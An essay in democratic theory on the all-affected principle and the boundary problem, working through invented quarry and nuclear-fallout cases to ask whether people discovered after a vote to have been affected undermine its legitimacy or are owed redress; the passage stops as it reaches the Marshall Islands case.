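# Ex ante and ex post affectedness and retroactive democratic legitimacy

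## Who counts as affected, before and after a decision

The all-affected principle holds that the people whom a collective decision relevantly affects should have influence over it. Democratic theorists offer it as an answer to the boundary problem, the question of who should belong to the demos, the group entitled to take part in a given democratic decision. A body applying the principle must choose the participants before it decides (*ex ante*), but it often becomes clear whom the decision helped or harmed only afterwards (*ex post*), sometimes decades later. The people who took part may therefore differ from the people who turn out to be affected. When they do, it is unclear whether the vote was legitimate, whether later discoveries can change that, and what compensation or a late hearing can do for people who were not consulted.

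### The boundary problem

Democracy presupposes a people that governs itself, but in 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl remarked that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who makes up that people. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018) quotes the remark and gives the Good Friday Agreement, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland, as a practical instance. Voters in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland took part in referendums on the agreement, while the British government acted for the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded those boundaries as a gerrymander. Both could be sincere democrats, but counting votes could not settle their disagreement, because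 it is about whose votes to count.

Voting on who belongs in the electorate does not help, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 article pioneered the subject, concluded that democratic theory alone cannot resolve disputes about boundaries. He conceded that if an undemocratic act set the community's boundaries, people may doubt the validity of its later decisions, however impeccable its procedures. Robert Goodin, writing in Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), calls this an unsatisfactory place to stop because it undermines the legitimacy of every democratic enactment.

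### The all-affected principle and its main rival

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the principle to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, that what touches all must be approved by all. Its modern use begins with Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in governing. He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he almost immediately listed its awkward results. Three people in one city might need to vote in different combinations on schools and on zoning. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend had suggested to him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in US elections, since what happens in the United States has profound consequences for them.

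Arrhenius works with a looser version, in which a person's influence depends on how much a decision affects them and can take the form of a vote, a veto, a right to speak or a right to make proposals. This lets him answer a well-known counterexample from Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to one woman. Her choice matters greatly to all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius agrees, and gives her a veto over whom she marries while the suitors remain free to plead their case. Not every effect counts. Someone's disgust at a neighbour's sexual habits may be real distress, but it gives him no power over the neighbour. A full theory would therefore need an index of the effects that matter, which Arrhenius leaves for later work.

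Arrhenius also separates a normative ideal, which sets a goal, from a decision method, which people use to approach it. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that maximises welfare without expecting anyone to calculate welfare before each act. Likewise, an observer can rank procedures by how close they come to including the right people, even though no town could assemble a new electorate for every by-law. He uses this distinction against Whelan's regress. Finding out whom a decision affects requires a theory of which effects matter and an analysis of consequences, not a prior vote. The distinction also matters for timing, because facts that nobody could have used when choosing the participants may still count when someone later measures the decision against the ideal.

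The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to those who must obey a decision. It appears to avoid the timing problem. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes Ludvig Beckman's argument that a government affects everyone in its jurisdiction equally by subjecting them to its authority, so anyone can know in advance who is affected. Lagerspetz replies that this is true only by stipulation, because many laws of his native Finland make no practical difference to him, and some foreign laws make as much difference as those do. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds subjection the better test in general, because living under enforceable rules shapes a whole life, but uses affectedness for bodies that coerce nobody, such as a residents' association. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest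 treating subjection as one way of being affected. An electorate of subjects still leaves out outsiders such as the foreigner downwind, and the hard cases of timing mostly concern them.

### What people knew, and what counts as an effect

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, list among the open questions whether the principle should enfranchise people whose interests a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. That question raises two separate issues. The first is what evidence the decision-makers had, meaning what they knew or had reason to believe when they chose. The second is what baseline to use in judging whether a decision makes someone better or worse off.

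In a 2009 passage that Arrhenius quotes at length, David Miller says that, in the simplest sense, a policy affects people when it makes them significantly better or worse off than they were in the *status quo ante*. He then imagines a group X choosing between two policies, one of which harms an outside group Y while the other leaves Y alone. Y is affected and should have had a vote if X picks the harmful policy, but not if X picks the other. The organisers would therefore have to know the result before they could draw up the list of voters. Lagerspetz finds the same problem in Goodin's 2007 article on the principle, since the content of a decision often determines whose interests it actually affects.

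Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom the decision could possibly affect. Any money or time that a decision-making body spends on one thing could have gone to another, so he concludes that, in principle, virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. He admits that this is impractical and asks which feasible arrangement would come closest. Lagerspetz objects that this abolishes the boundaries the principle was adopted to draw. Any workable electorate must have limits, and the principle no longer gives a reason to set them in one place rather than another.

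Goodin also argues for erring on the side of inclusion. He reasons that people with nothing at stake will vote at random, so their votes will cancel out and the people with real interests will decide. If this were right, it would solve the timing problem, because an organiser unsure who will be affected could invite everybody. Lagerspetz tests the argument on a decision that affects one thousand people and leaves one million unaffected. If the million voted at random or stayed at home, they would do no harm. But people also vote on trivial interests, mistaken ones and old prejudices, and then the unaffected million can outvote the thousand. Including too many people can therefore cause harm too, so it is not a safe default when an organiser is in doubt.

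Arrhenius rejects Miller's baseline, the past, and compares the options with one another instead. Suppose that policy 1 is worth 10 to group X and −10 to group Y, while policy 2 is worth 5 to X and 0 to Y. Policy 2 leaves Y as it was, but it spares Y the loss of 10 that policy 1 would bring. So Y has 10 units at stake in the choice and X has 5, whichever policy wins. Who is affected therefore depends on the options people face and not on the result, which removes the circularity.

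This reply solves the problem about the baseline but not the one about evidence. Arrhenius wants to include those whose interests "are actually at stake", as distinct from those whose interests might be. Alternatively, he suggests scaling each person's influence to the probability that the decision affects her interests. He does not choose between the two proposals, because either answers Miller's charge that the demos must include all humankind. But they can include different people, because what is actually at stake depends on the world, while a probability depends on someone's evidence about the world. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, favours the evidence-based approach. His demos includes all those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take.

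This section therefore distinguishes three groups, using labels that are not standard in the literature. People are *foreseen as affected* if at least one of the options could be expected to affect them, given the evidence at the time of decision. People are *at stake in fact* if the available options really differ in value for them, whether or not anyone knows it. People are *actually affected* if the option the body carried out made them better or worse off than they were before. This last definition is Miller's, and it includes winners as well as losers. Whether winners deserve a say is disputed. Lagerspetz thinks it clear that only harm can create a right to participate. Bengtson, in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, disagrees with those who confine the claim to the harmed, and argues that the answer depends on the reasons behind the principle.

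### Two quarries and three villages

An invented case shows how much the groups can differ. A town must open a quarry at either a north or a south site. Everyone expects the north quarry to bring dust and noise to the 100 people of a neighboring village, and the south quarry to do the same to the 60 people of another. Nobody knows that the north quarry would also pollute the water of 40 people in a village downstream, and no survey available to the town would have revealed it. The example counts only these villagers, not the townspeople.

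| Group | North village (100) | South village (60) | Downstream village (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen as affected | yes | yes | no | 160 |
| At stake in fact | yes | yes | yes | 200 |
| Actually affected if the town digs in the north | yes | no | yes | 140 |
| Actually affected if the town digs in the south | no | yes | no | 60 |

The lower two rows support Miller's complaint. Suppose every outsider votes for the quarry that spares her own village. If only the 140 people the north quarry would affect can vote, they all choose the south quarry, and if only the 60 people the south quarry would affect can vote, they all choose the north. Neither quarry can win among the people it would harm, so even a perfect forecast of the result would not yield a stable list of voters.

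The gap between 160 and 200 is different because it comes from ignorance alone. Here it doesn't change the result, since the south wins by 100 to 60 with 160 people voting and by 140 to 60 with all 200. But if the south village had held 120 people, there would have been 220 voters instead of 160, and the north would have won by 120 to 100. Adding the 40 missing votes would then have reversed the result, with the south winning by 140 to 120.

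Headcounts can also understate how much of the electorate is missing. Angell and Huseby argue that a person's voting weight should rise in proportion to how much the decision affects her, because this best respects her autonomy. If fouled water harms each person downstream five times as much as dust harms each of the others, the 40 people downstream should have a combined weight of 200, against 160 for everyone else. By that standard the town, through no fault of its own, has left out more than half of the rightful voting weight.

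Much depends on the phrase "through no fault of its own". If the town had skipped a groundwater test that any competent engineer would have ordered, the pollution would have been foreseeable in the ordinary sense of the word, even though nobody foresaw it, and Hultin Rosenberg's principle would include the downstream village. If the geologists had put the chance of pollution at one in ten, Arrhenius's probabilistic alternative would give each of the 40 a tenth of the influence they would have had if pollution were certain. Both rules depend on what the town knew or could have learned. When nobody could have known, the group at stake in fact is the only one that includes the 40 whichever quarry the town picks.

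Who counts as affected also depends on which options are offered. Suppose another 30 people live on the one road that leads to both sites and will suffer the same lorries either way. Compared with the past, the decision harms them whichever site is chosen. But because north and south are equally bad for them, Arrhenius's test gives them no say in the choice between the two. If "no quarry" is added to the ballot, they do have a stake in the outcome. Whoever writes the list of options therefore has some control over who counts as affected. Fung and Gray report that several theorists want the principle to cover this background power over agendas as well as explicit decisions.

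### Legitimacy and justice

People might object that the quarry decision was illegitimate or that it was unjust. A decision is legitimate, roughly, when those who made it had the right to make it for the people who must live with it, which depends largely on who took part and how. It is just when its effects on people are fair. Laura Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024) separates the questions of who should decide, by what process, and what the right answer would be. The proper university committee may weigh the candidates for a lectureship carefully and still choose someone who proves a disappointment. If the town polled all 200 outsiders, chose the north site by a proper vote of everyone concerned, and then refused to pay for clean water, it would be acting unjustly but with a good claim to legitimacy. If a council consulted nobody but chose the least damaging site and compensated each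 household generously, the villagers could still object that it had no right to decide for them.

Defenders of the principle differ over what is wrong when affected people have no say. Melissa Williams, as Fung and Gray present her, treats the principle as a criterion of legitimate democracy, so that democratic legitimacy is at stake when a decision affects people in important ways and they lack influence over it. Mark Warren ties the principle to fairness in his chapter *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, where he argues that having a say lets people who depend on one another govern themselves and develop their abilities.

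Miller doubts that having an interest in a decision is enough to entitle someone to take part in making it. If the point of a vote is to protect the voter, it may fail, as when the 60 people of the south village vote and lose by 100 to 60. If the point is that people must be allowed to join the argument over a decision before it is imposed on them, the losers had that chance, but Miller thinks that having an interest at stake seldom requires so much. When several firms bid for a government contract, their employees may have a great deal to lose. Nobody proposes to seat them on the panel that awards it, but they can demand that the panel give their interests due consideration. Valentini similarly argues that being affected more often entitles people to have their interests weighed than to take part in the decision, and that even the claim to have their interests weighed has exceptions.

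The objection has force, but it does not apply equally to all three uses of affectedness. When organisers use affectedness to choose participants, they can include only the people they expect to be affected, whatever the ideal may be. Miller's doubts apply most strongly to this use, and the quarry case gives them some support, since nobody could have considered the downstream village's interests or given it a ballot.

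Critics who use affectedness to judge a past decision can draw on everything that has come to light since, and must then choose a standard. The town's poll was in order if judged by the 160, but judged by the 200, it left out a fifth of those entitled to take part. That holds even if the town dug in the south and the 40 never learned how close they had come to danger.

A claim to redress (compensation, repair or apology given after harm) depends on a different test, whether the chosen quarry actually left someone worse off. The baseline that caused Miller's circle is the natural one here, because the outcome is known by the time anyone asks for compensation. The 30 people on the road may have a claim to redress without any claim to a vote between north and south. If the town digs in the north, the south village had as good a claim to a vote as anyone but has suffered no harm. The downstream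 village has been harmed and also missed a vote. Clean water would remedy the harm. It is harder to say whether the missing votes are a separate fault in the decision when nobody could have known whom to ask, and compensation would not settle that question.

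## An imagined vote on a nuclear test whose fallout lands elsewhere

The village downstream of the north quarry had no vote, and nobody knew that it should have had one. Whether such an omission counts against a decision is easier to see in a case with higher stakes, which can be built from an example by Arrhenius. He imagines that the US government resumes open-air nuclear tests and predicts several deaths and injuries from the fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosions. It can test above the Nevada desert, where the fallout would reach only US citizens, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. The government holds a referendum in the United States, and a vast majority chooses the border.

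Arrhenius uses the example against the rule that existing state borders settle who may vote. Under that rule the referendum had no democratic flaw, although no Mexican could vote in it. He compares it with a real case, Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant, which was built on the coast opposite Copenhagen, with the whole city within 40 kilometres. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament, while Danes could do little more than lobby them. Arrhenius suspects that most Danes would have seen a democratic problem in this, even though the serious accident they risked never happened.

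The organisers of the imagined referendum knew where the fallout would land and left those people out. Now suppose that a joint commission gives a vote to everyone expected to be exposed at either of two possible sites. Forecasters expect a desert test to expose 460 people, all in Nevada, and a border test to expose 540 people, all in Mexico. All 1,000 vote for the site that would spare them, so the desert wins by 540 to 460, and the government tests there. The high-altitude wind then turns in a way that the forecasters' records gave them no reason to expect. The fallout misses the 460 people in Nevada and lands on 100 people who live on a plateau that every forecast had placed out of danger. Many of them fall ill, and they ask what right 1,000 strangers had to vote on the matter without them.

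### Four answers

None of the theorists discussed so far works through a case like this, so the four answers below are reconstructed from what they and others say about similar problems. The answers' names are only for convenience.

According to the *evidence answer*, the decision was legitimate when the commission counted the votes, and the weather could not change that. The organisers had a duty to find the people who were at risk according to the forecasts and give them a say, and they did so. Hultin Rosenberg's appeal to foreseeable consequences leads to this answer, and so does Arrhenius's proposal to scale influence to probability, provided that the probabilities are the forecasters' own. The best argument for the evidence answer is that people need to know whether a decision is legitimate when it is made, so that they can choose whether to obey it, pay for it or resist it, and they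 cannot apply a standard that depends on facts nobody has.

The *stakes answer* is that the vote lacked full legitimacy from the start, because 100 people whose health was at stake had no part in it. Nobody knew this, but a diagnosis can be wrong even when every test supported it. Arrhenius's other proposal, to count actual stakes, supports this answer, and his distinction between ideals and decision methods answers the complaint that the organisers could not have complied. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, offers a parallel defence about future generations, whom no present vote can include. He thinks that the impossibility of meeting a requirement gives us no reason to prefer a theory of legitimacy without it, because the choice of theory only changes which decisions count as legitimate.

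On both the evidence answer and the stakes answer, the decision's legitimacy was fixed on the day of the vote, even if people learn the truth about it later. Neither answer involves *retroactive legitimacy*, meaning legitimacy that a past decision gains or loses through later facts or acts.

On the *provisional answer*, the vote was legitimate until the illness on the plateau came to light and then ceased to be, much as a guilty verdict binds everyone until an appeal court quashes it on fresh evidence. This lets people act on a decision without claiming more certainty than they have. The answer looks strongest when a decision has continuing effects. If the government had planned ten tests, it could hardly justify the second by citing a vote that left out the people on the plateau.

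But that example can be explained without retroactivity. Going ahead with the second test is a new decision, and on the new evidence the people of the plateau are foreseeable victims who should vote on it. Gosseries discusses a similar view of old laws, on which the living implicitly re-enact whatever rules they leave in force. He finds this view plausible, but also the alternative, that dead legislators still exercise authority over us. Applied to the tests, the re-enactment view means that the original vote authorized the first explosion, and that people who know about the plateau must authorize the next. The provisional answer is then distinctive only for a single, finished act, where its defenders must explain how a change in the wind on Tuesday could remove a right that the voters had on Monday.

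On the *redress answer*, the vote remains legitimate, but the fallout creates new duties. The government must treat and compensate the people on the plateau, hear their complaint, and review the decision before anyone repeats it. Similarly, a person may be entitled to do something and still have to pay for the damage. Gosseries separates legitimacy from justice in this way, arguing that a country that builds a power plant may not need to give its neighbours a vote but may still have demanding duties towards them. Goodin argues for enfranchising nearly everyone, but on his argument a state that will not give outsiders a vote could compensate them instead.

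### Justifying a risk to the people who bear it

Much of the philosophical debate about when a risk is justifiable to the people it threatens is among contractualists. They follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that conduct is right only if it accords with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, a government that imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person separately. Contractualists disagree about whether a person may complain only about her prospects or also about how things will turn out.

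Ex ante contractualism, which Frick (2015) defends in *Contractualism and social risk*, evaluates policies by people's prospects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* states the view as a duty to satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on the expected value of each policy for the claimant. Scanlon's original version, now called ex post contractualism, evaluates policies by the outcomes that people will foreseeably suffer. Suppose that a test will kill one resident of a town of 10,000 and nobody can tell which. Each resident's ex ante complaint is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. The ex post complaint is about a death, and the low probability that any particular resident would be the victim does not weaken it.

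The label "ex post" is misleading, because ex post contractualists ask before anyone acts what complaint the eventual victim will have, whoever that turns out to be. If nobody could have foreseen harm to anyone outside the 1,000 voters, ex post contractualism gives the people on the plateau no stronger complaint than ex ante contractualism does. The two views differ when forecasters know that stray fallout will land on somebody but cannot say on whom.

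Both views face objections. Several philosophers have objected that the ex post view would forbid useful activities such as aviation and bridge building because each predictably kills someone, and Scanlon was aware that his theory might be too confining. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has far-reaching implications that many opponents of consequentialism would find very hard to accept, and recommends the ex post view. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third position, on which we should discount a complaint by the objective risk of harm, not by the risk the evidence suggests. This position is the closest to the stakes answer. If the real state of the upper air gave the plateau a one in five chance of fallout, its people had a complaint of that strength, even though every forecast put the chance at zero.

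Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, criticise the appeal to prospects with an example. Two children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them, and she can make only one of two medicines. On a scale where full sight is worth 1, the first medicine leaves both children considerably impaired, at 0.8. The second leaves one child with full sight and the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with full sight. The second medicine therefore offers each child a slightly better prospect, with an expected value of 0.825.

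Teresa, however, gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. She would choose the first medicine if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky child, and also if she knew that Adam would be. She therefore knows what she would choose with full information, even though she lacks it, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. She could defend the other choice by saying that she did the best she could for each child, given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that approval given in ignorance justifies little. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose, she could not justify the outcome to him by saying that his guardian, who did not know, thought the gamble worth taking.

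Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respecting autonomy means doing as people ask, even for adults who can speak for themselves. They find it unclear that deferring to badly informed wishes promotes anyone's autonomy, and they argue that we need to defer only on choices that a person has a right to make. They accept that someone whom both people have appointed to serve their interests may have good reason to follow their wishes, but they see public officials differently. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine breast screening for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected drawbacks for each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that the officials should also have cared about the women who would end up worst off because of undiagnosed cancer.

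They do not apply this reasoning to voting, but it weakens one defence of the nuclear test, which is that 1,000 people took part in the decision, based on the best forecasts available. The forecasts were wrong, and the 1,000 had no obvious right to accept a risk on behalf of the people on the plateau. The commission was at most an agent of the people on its list.

The argument does not establish the stakes answer. It works only if the decision-maker can tell that one option would be best however the facts turn out. If Teresa were treating Adam alone, the second medicine would be best in one case and the first in the other, so she could not use the argument to choose between them. The commission was in a similar position because it could not infer from its forecasts that anyone was missing.

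### Guidance, and the temptation not to look

Under the evidence answer, the organisers can identify whom to include before the vote by collecting forecasts, listing the people at risk and inviting them. The stakes answer requires them to include the right people but provides no method for finding them.

The stakes answer can still guide the organisers when they know that their evidence is incomplete. Suppose that forecasters expect stray fallout to land on one of two plateaus, each equally likely. The organisers then know in advance that a vote of the 1,000 alone will leave out people whose health is at stake, as Teresa knows that one child will lose. They could invite both plateaus and give each resident half the influence they would have if exposure were certain, or appoint someone to speak for whichever community the fallout reaches. But when nobody suspects a stray plume, the stakes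 answer offers no guidance beyond the evidence answer.

The evidence answer has a different weakness, which is that if legitimacy depends on what the organisers knew, a government can shorten its list of voters by commissioning fewer forecasts. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve rule out the crudest version of this, because Teresa must obtain relevant information that is easy and free to get, and ignorance does not excuse her if she fails to. Real surveys cost money and cause delay, so a rule for governments would need a threshold for how much study is enough. A reasonable threshold would rise with the possible harm, requiring far more study before a nuclear test than before opening a quarry. Ignorance would then excuse only organisers who had done the required study. The evidence answer survives with this amendment, though people will disagree about how much study was enough, usually after they know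 what the study missed.

The temptation to stay ignorant continues after the vote. Under the provisional answer, the decision remains legitimate until somebody shows that it harmed people outside the electorate, so a government defending the vote has a reason not to measure radiation on the plateau. The redress answer can create the same incentive, because the government will pay only people whose illness someone has traced to the test. One precaution is to give the monitoring to a body that neither conducts the tests nor pays the claims.

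### Old decisions and retroactive law

If the stakes answer is right, any past decision may turn out to have left somebody out. People who signed contracts, built houses or gave up other plans because of a decision could then find that it had never been fully legitimate. But the stakes answer does not imply that such a decision is automatically void. People still have to decide what to do about the defect, and they may have good reason to leave the decision in place because others have relied on it.

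Lawyers have long worried about a similar instability in retroactive laws, which apply to conduct that took place before they came into force. Gosseries summarises the main objections. A rule can encourage or deter people only if they know about it when they act. If legislators can change the rules for past conduct, people cannot predict how the law will treat them, and cautious people will hold back from useful activities. Legislators who already know what everyone did can also write the rule to protect their friends.

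These objections are strong when the standard of affectedness is changed after a vote. Suppose the commission had announced that it would count only people who faced a serious risk to their health. After the test, opponents of the government propose that anxiety should also count, which would mean that thousands of frightened people in neighbouring states should have had a vote. The opponents have chosen a definition to fit the result they want. The people of the plateau, by contrast, want to apply the commission's own standard to facts that it lacked. This leaves less room for favouritism because the rule stays the same, although whoever pays for the later studies can still decide which communities to examine. The objection about incentives also keeps some force, since a commission cannot respond to a fact that it had no means of discovering.

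A later act can also change the status of an earlier one. Gosseries imagines a society that legalises same-sex marriage and treats past ceremonies as valid from the day the couples signed. Couples could then claim tax advantages and benefits they should have received years before. Retroactive validity makes sense where, as here, a legal system confers the status. Moral legitimacy is harder to alter retroactively, because it is not clear that anyone confers it. A parliament could declare the vote on the test valid or invalid for legal purposes without settling whether people on the plateau should have had a say.

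The marriage example also puts a time limit on the redress answer. Gosseries thinks a society can enforce a retroactive rule only by compensating those who suffered, because nobody can undo the past, and it can compensate them only while they are alive. If an illness takes forty years to appear and claims take another ten to settle, some of the people entitled to redress will die before they receive it.

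### Luck

Suppose two countries hold the same vote on the same forecasts. In one the wind blows as forecast, and in the other it turns towards the plateau. Under the evidence answer, the two votes are equally legitimate, which seems fair because the organisers did the same things. Under the provisional answer, one government loses legitimacy and the other keeps it, although only the weather differed.

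On the stakes answer, if the state of the atmosphere had already settled the wind's course when people voted, only the unlucky country's vote excluded a group that had something at stake. If the wind was a matter of real chance, both plateaus faced the same danger and both votes had the same defect. The plateau that escaped would then be like Copenhagen, because its people could complain that they were exposed to the danger even though it did not injure them.

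Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* (1976) contains the best-known argument that results can justify a choice. Williams describes a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Only success will justify the choice, and the painter cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. Painting badly after he arrived would count against the choice itself, but an injury on the journey would not show that he was wrong, because it would leave unknown whether he had the gift.

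A supporter of the provisional answer could borrow this distinction. If the bomb had failed to explode, we would have learned nothing about the vote, but the vote was meant to give a say to the people the fallout endangered, and it failed to do that. However, Williams is describing how someone looks back on his own life, and he allows that even a successful painter may be unable to justify himself to the family he left. Legitimacy is a claim on other people, so a justification that works only for the person who took the gamble would not answer the people on the plateau.

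Williams's essay supports the redress answer more strongly. He also describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that no bystander feels, and may want to make amends. We would think something was wrong with him if he treated the death as just another piece of bad news. A commission that followed every forecast could likewise have done nothing blameworthy and still have obligations towards the plateau that an uninvolved government would not.

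Contractualists have found it hard to turn that thought into a duty to pay. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers the victims of risky but socially beneficial activities and argues that ex ante contractualism fails to show that they are owed compensation. If the risk was justifiable to each person because of her prospects at the time, her complaint has already been answered, and there is nothing left to compensate. The article concerns routine risks, but a nuclear test is one of the large, one-time impositions that Frick concentrates on. The conclusion is harder to accept in such a case, because a road accident victim has usually benefited from roads for years, while the people on the plateau may gain nothing from the test.

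The government can avoid part of this problem by promising, before the vote, to compensate anyone the fallout injures, whether or not she was on the list of voters. People often cite compensation as one of the things that make a risky activity permissible, and the promise would be one of the terms that make this risk acceptable. The people on the plateau would then be claiming what the government had already promised. This would make the redress answer much easier to defend, because the duty to pay would no longer rest on luck alone, though the people on the plateau would still have no vote.

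The plateau's exposure can't be dismissed as misfortune rather than unfairness just because the wind determined where the fallout landed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distinguish two reasons for valuing equal chances: they prevent favouritism, and a chance is itself a good that people can share equally. Neither reason covers this case. The wind's direction involved no favouritism, but nobody arranged for the risks to be equal, and they were not. Even if they had been, people on the plateau could still question who had decided to impose them.

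### Would the missing votes have changed the result?

These difficulties seem avoidable if we add the votes of the people who were left out and see whether the result changes. If it does not, the omission did no damage to the decision.

The desert won by 80 votes. If 80 of the 100 people on the plateau had voted against it and 20 for it, it would still have won, by 560 to 540. With 90 against and 10 in favour, the vote would have been tied. With 91 against and 9 in favour, the desert would have lost by 549 to 551. The result of the check therefore depends on whether more or fewer than 90 people on the plateau would have voted against the desert.

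After the test, all 100 say they would have opposed the desert site. But they now know where the fallout went, which no voter knew at the time of the vote. Every forecast had put them out of danger from both sites, so they might have split evenly or stayed at home. The check therefore needs an assumption about what the extra voters know, and its result can depend on that assumption.

Giving only the plateau knowledge of the plume's real course is also arbitrary. The 460 people in Nevada voted against the desert because they expected fallout that never reached them. If they had known the plume's course too, they would have had nothing at stake and could have abstained. Assuming that a border test would have gone as forecast, the 540 people in Mexico would still have voted for the desert, which would have won by 540 to 100.

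| Who votes, and what they know | For the desert | For the border | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vote, on the forecasts | 540 | 460 | desert |
| Plateau added, on the forecasts, splitting evenly | 590 | 510 | desert |
| Plateau added, 80 against the desert | 560 | 540 | desert |
| Plateau added, 91 against the desert | 549 | 551 | border |
| Plateau added, alone in knowing where the fallout went | 540 | 560 | border |
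| Everyone knows where the desert fallout went | 540 | 100 | desert |

The border wins comfortably only when the plateau has information that the other voters lack. Voting weights could produce a different reversal. Under the proportional weighting Angell and Huseby favour, the 100 people on the plateau would outweigh the 540 in Mexico once each had more than 5.4 times as much at stake as each person in Mexico. That might happen if the wind had dropped the whole plume on one small community. The check would then depend on measurements of illness and radiation as well as guesses about votes.

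Some democrats still have a good reason to use the check. Arrhenius describes an epistemic conception of democracy, on which voting is valuable because it tends to produce better decisions. On that view, who votes matters only because it affects the decision, and leaving people out may do little harm if the decision stays the same. But if the principle is about the fair distribution of influence, as Arrhenius thinks, the check measures the wrong thing. He distinguishes potential influence, which a person has if some possible pattern of votes would make her vote decisive, from actual influence, which depends on how often her vote is decisive. In a vote of 540 to 460, any one of the 1,000 voters could have stayed at home without changing the result. It would be absurd to conclude that the commission could have struck any one of them off the list without wronging her. The people on the plateau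 lacked even potential influence, however the count went.

The check also holds everyone else's vote constant. But influence, as Arrhenius describes it, includes the power to change other people's beliefs and to shape the options on the agenda. Herders on the plateau might have known about a seasonal wind missing from the forecasters' records. With a place at the hearings, they could have warned the commission, which might then have moved the date or looked for a third site. In that case the commission was ignorant partly because the herders were left out, and adding 100 votes to the old total would miss the most important effect their presence could have had.

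### The people whom the rejected site would have harmed

The last row of the table assumes that a border test would have gone as forecast, but nobody carried one out, so nobody knows whether it would have. Suppose the same wind would have blown the border plume away from the 540 people in Mexico and onto 150 people on a stretch of coast. The people on the coast then had as much at stake in the vote as the people on the plateau, because choosing the desert spared them an illness that the border test would have caused.

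If everyone had known where both plumes would go, neither the 540 nor the 460 would have had anything at stake. The real conflict was between the plateau and the coast, and the commission let neither vote. If each community had voted for the site that spared it, the desert would have won by 150 to 100. The 1,000 voters also chose the desert, but for reasons that turned out to be false.

An investigator who draws up a list of those affected after the test will work from medical records and radiation readings, so she will list the 100 people on the plateau and none of the 150 on the coast. If the government then lets those listed vote on whether the test should have gone ahead in the desert, they will reject it by 100 to 0, just as neither quarry could win a vote among the villagers it would harm.

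Her list can be used to pay compensation, but not to decide whether the original vote included the right people. Deciding that requires an estimate of what the rejected option would have done and to whom. Such estimates are uncertain, and few people have a reason to ask for one. People on the coast do not know that they were in danger, and people on the plateau have no interest in finding 150 people who benefited from the plateau's misfortune.

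The gap does practical harm if the government responds to the complaint from people on the plateau by moving the next test to the border. Everyone who gave evidence will have favoured the move, and the original 540 voters in Mexico may be invited again because they are on the old list. Unless someone models the fallout plume from a border test using what is now known about the wind, people on the coast will be left out of the second vote, as plateau residents were left out of the first.

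## Compensation after the fallout: the Marshall Islands and the American downwinders

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and the fallout landed on people whom nobody had consulted or evacuated. The case resembles the imagined plateau, except that nobody held a vote. The US government eventually paid some of the islanders, as well as some of its own citizens who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. Theorists sometimes suggest compensating people for harm when not everyone affected can be given a vote, and these two programmes test that suggestion.

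### Goodin's alternatives to a universal vote

Goodin made the suggestion in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), where he also argued that virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. No such electorate exists, so he considered two substitutes.

One option is to limit what a decision-making body may do. According to a reader's notes, Goodin (2021) thinks a consistent democrat must either let an electorate decide everything or confine its power to matters in which its members have a direct interest. If a council is not allowed to pollute a river, the people downstream have much less reason to demand seats on the council.

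The other is compensation. Goodin proposes a globally agreed body of law under which people could claim payment when a decision taken elsewhere damages their interests. He accepts that international law and public economics normally give affected people less than a share in the decision. Lawyers draw a similar contrast between a property rule, under which nobody may take your field unless you agree to sell, and a liability rule, under which someone may take it without asking and pay what a court or an official thinks it is worth.

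Goodin has since given limits on power a larger role. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argues that people whose interests a democracy affects should have the vote "or equivalent protections". His main example is future generations, who cannot vote now. He says a majority that overrides their protected interests acts undemocratically, even if it follows every procedure, and he imagines a Commissioner for the Future who could complain on their behalf. His later chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) treats limited government as a separate principle about how a group should be governed, not who belongs to it. *Defining the demos* (2012) moves further from voting and argues that democrats should ask what a group may permissibly do rather than who makes the decision. On that view, dropping fallout on an inhabited atoll is wrong regardless of who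 votes for it.

Of Goodin's two alternatives, limits on power apply before anyone acts and can protect people nobody has thought to list. Compensation comes afterwards, so it can cover harm nobody foresaw, but someone has to identify the victims and decide what they have lost. Both tasks proved difficult in the Marshall Islands, and the government that caused the harm played a large part in each.

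### Castle Bravo

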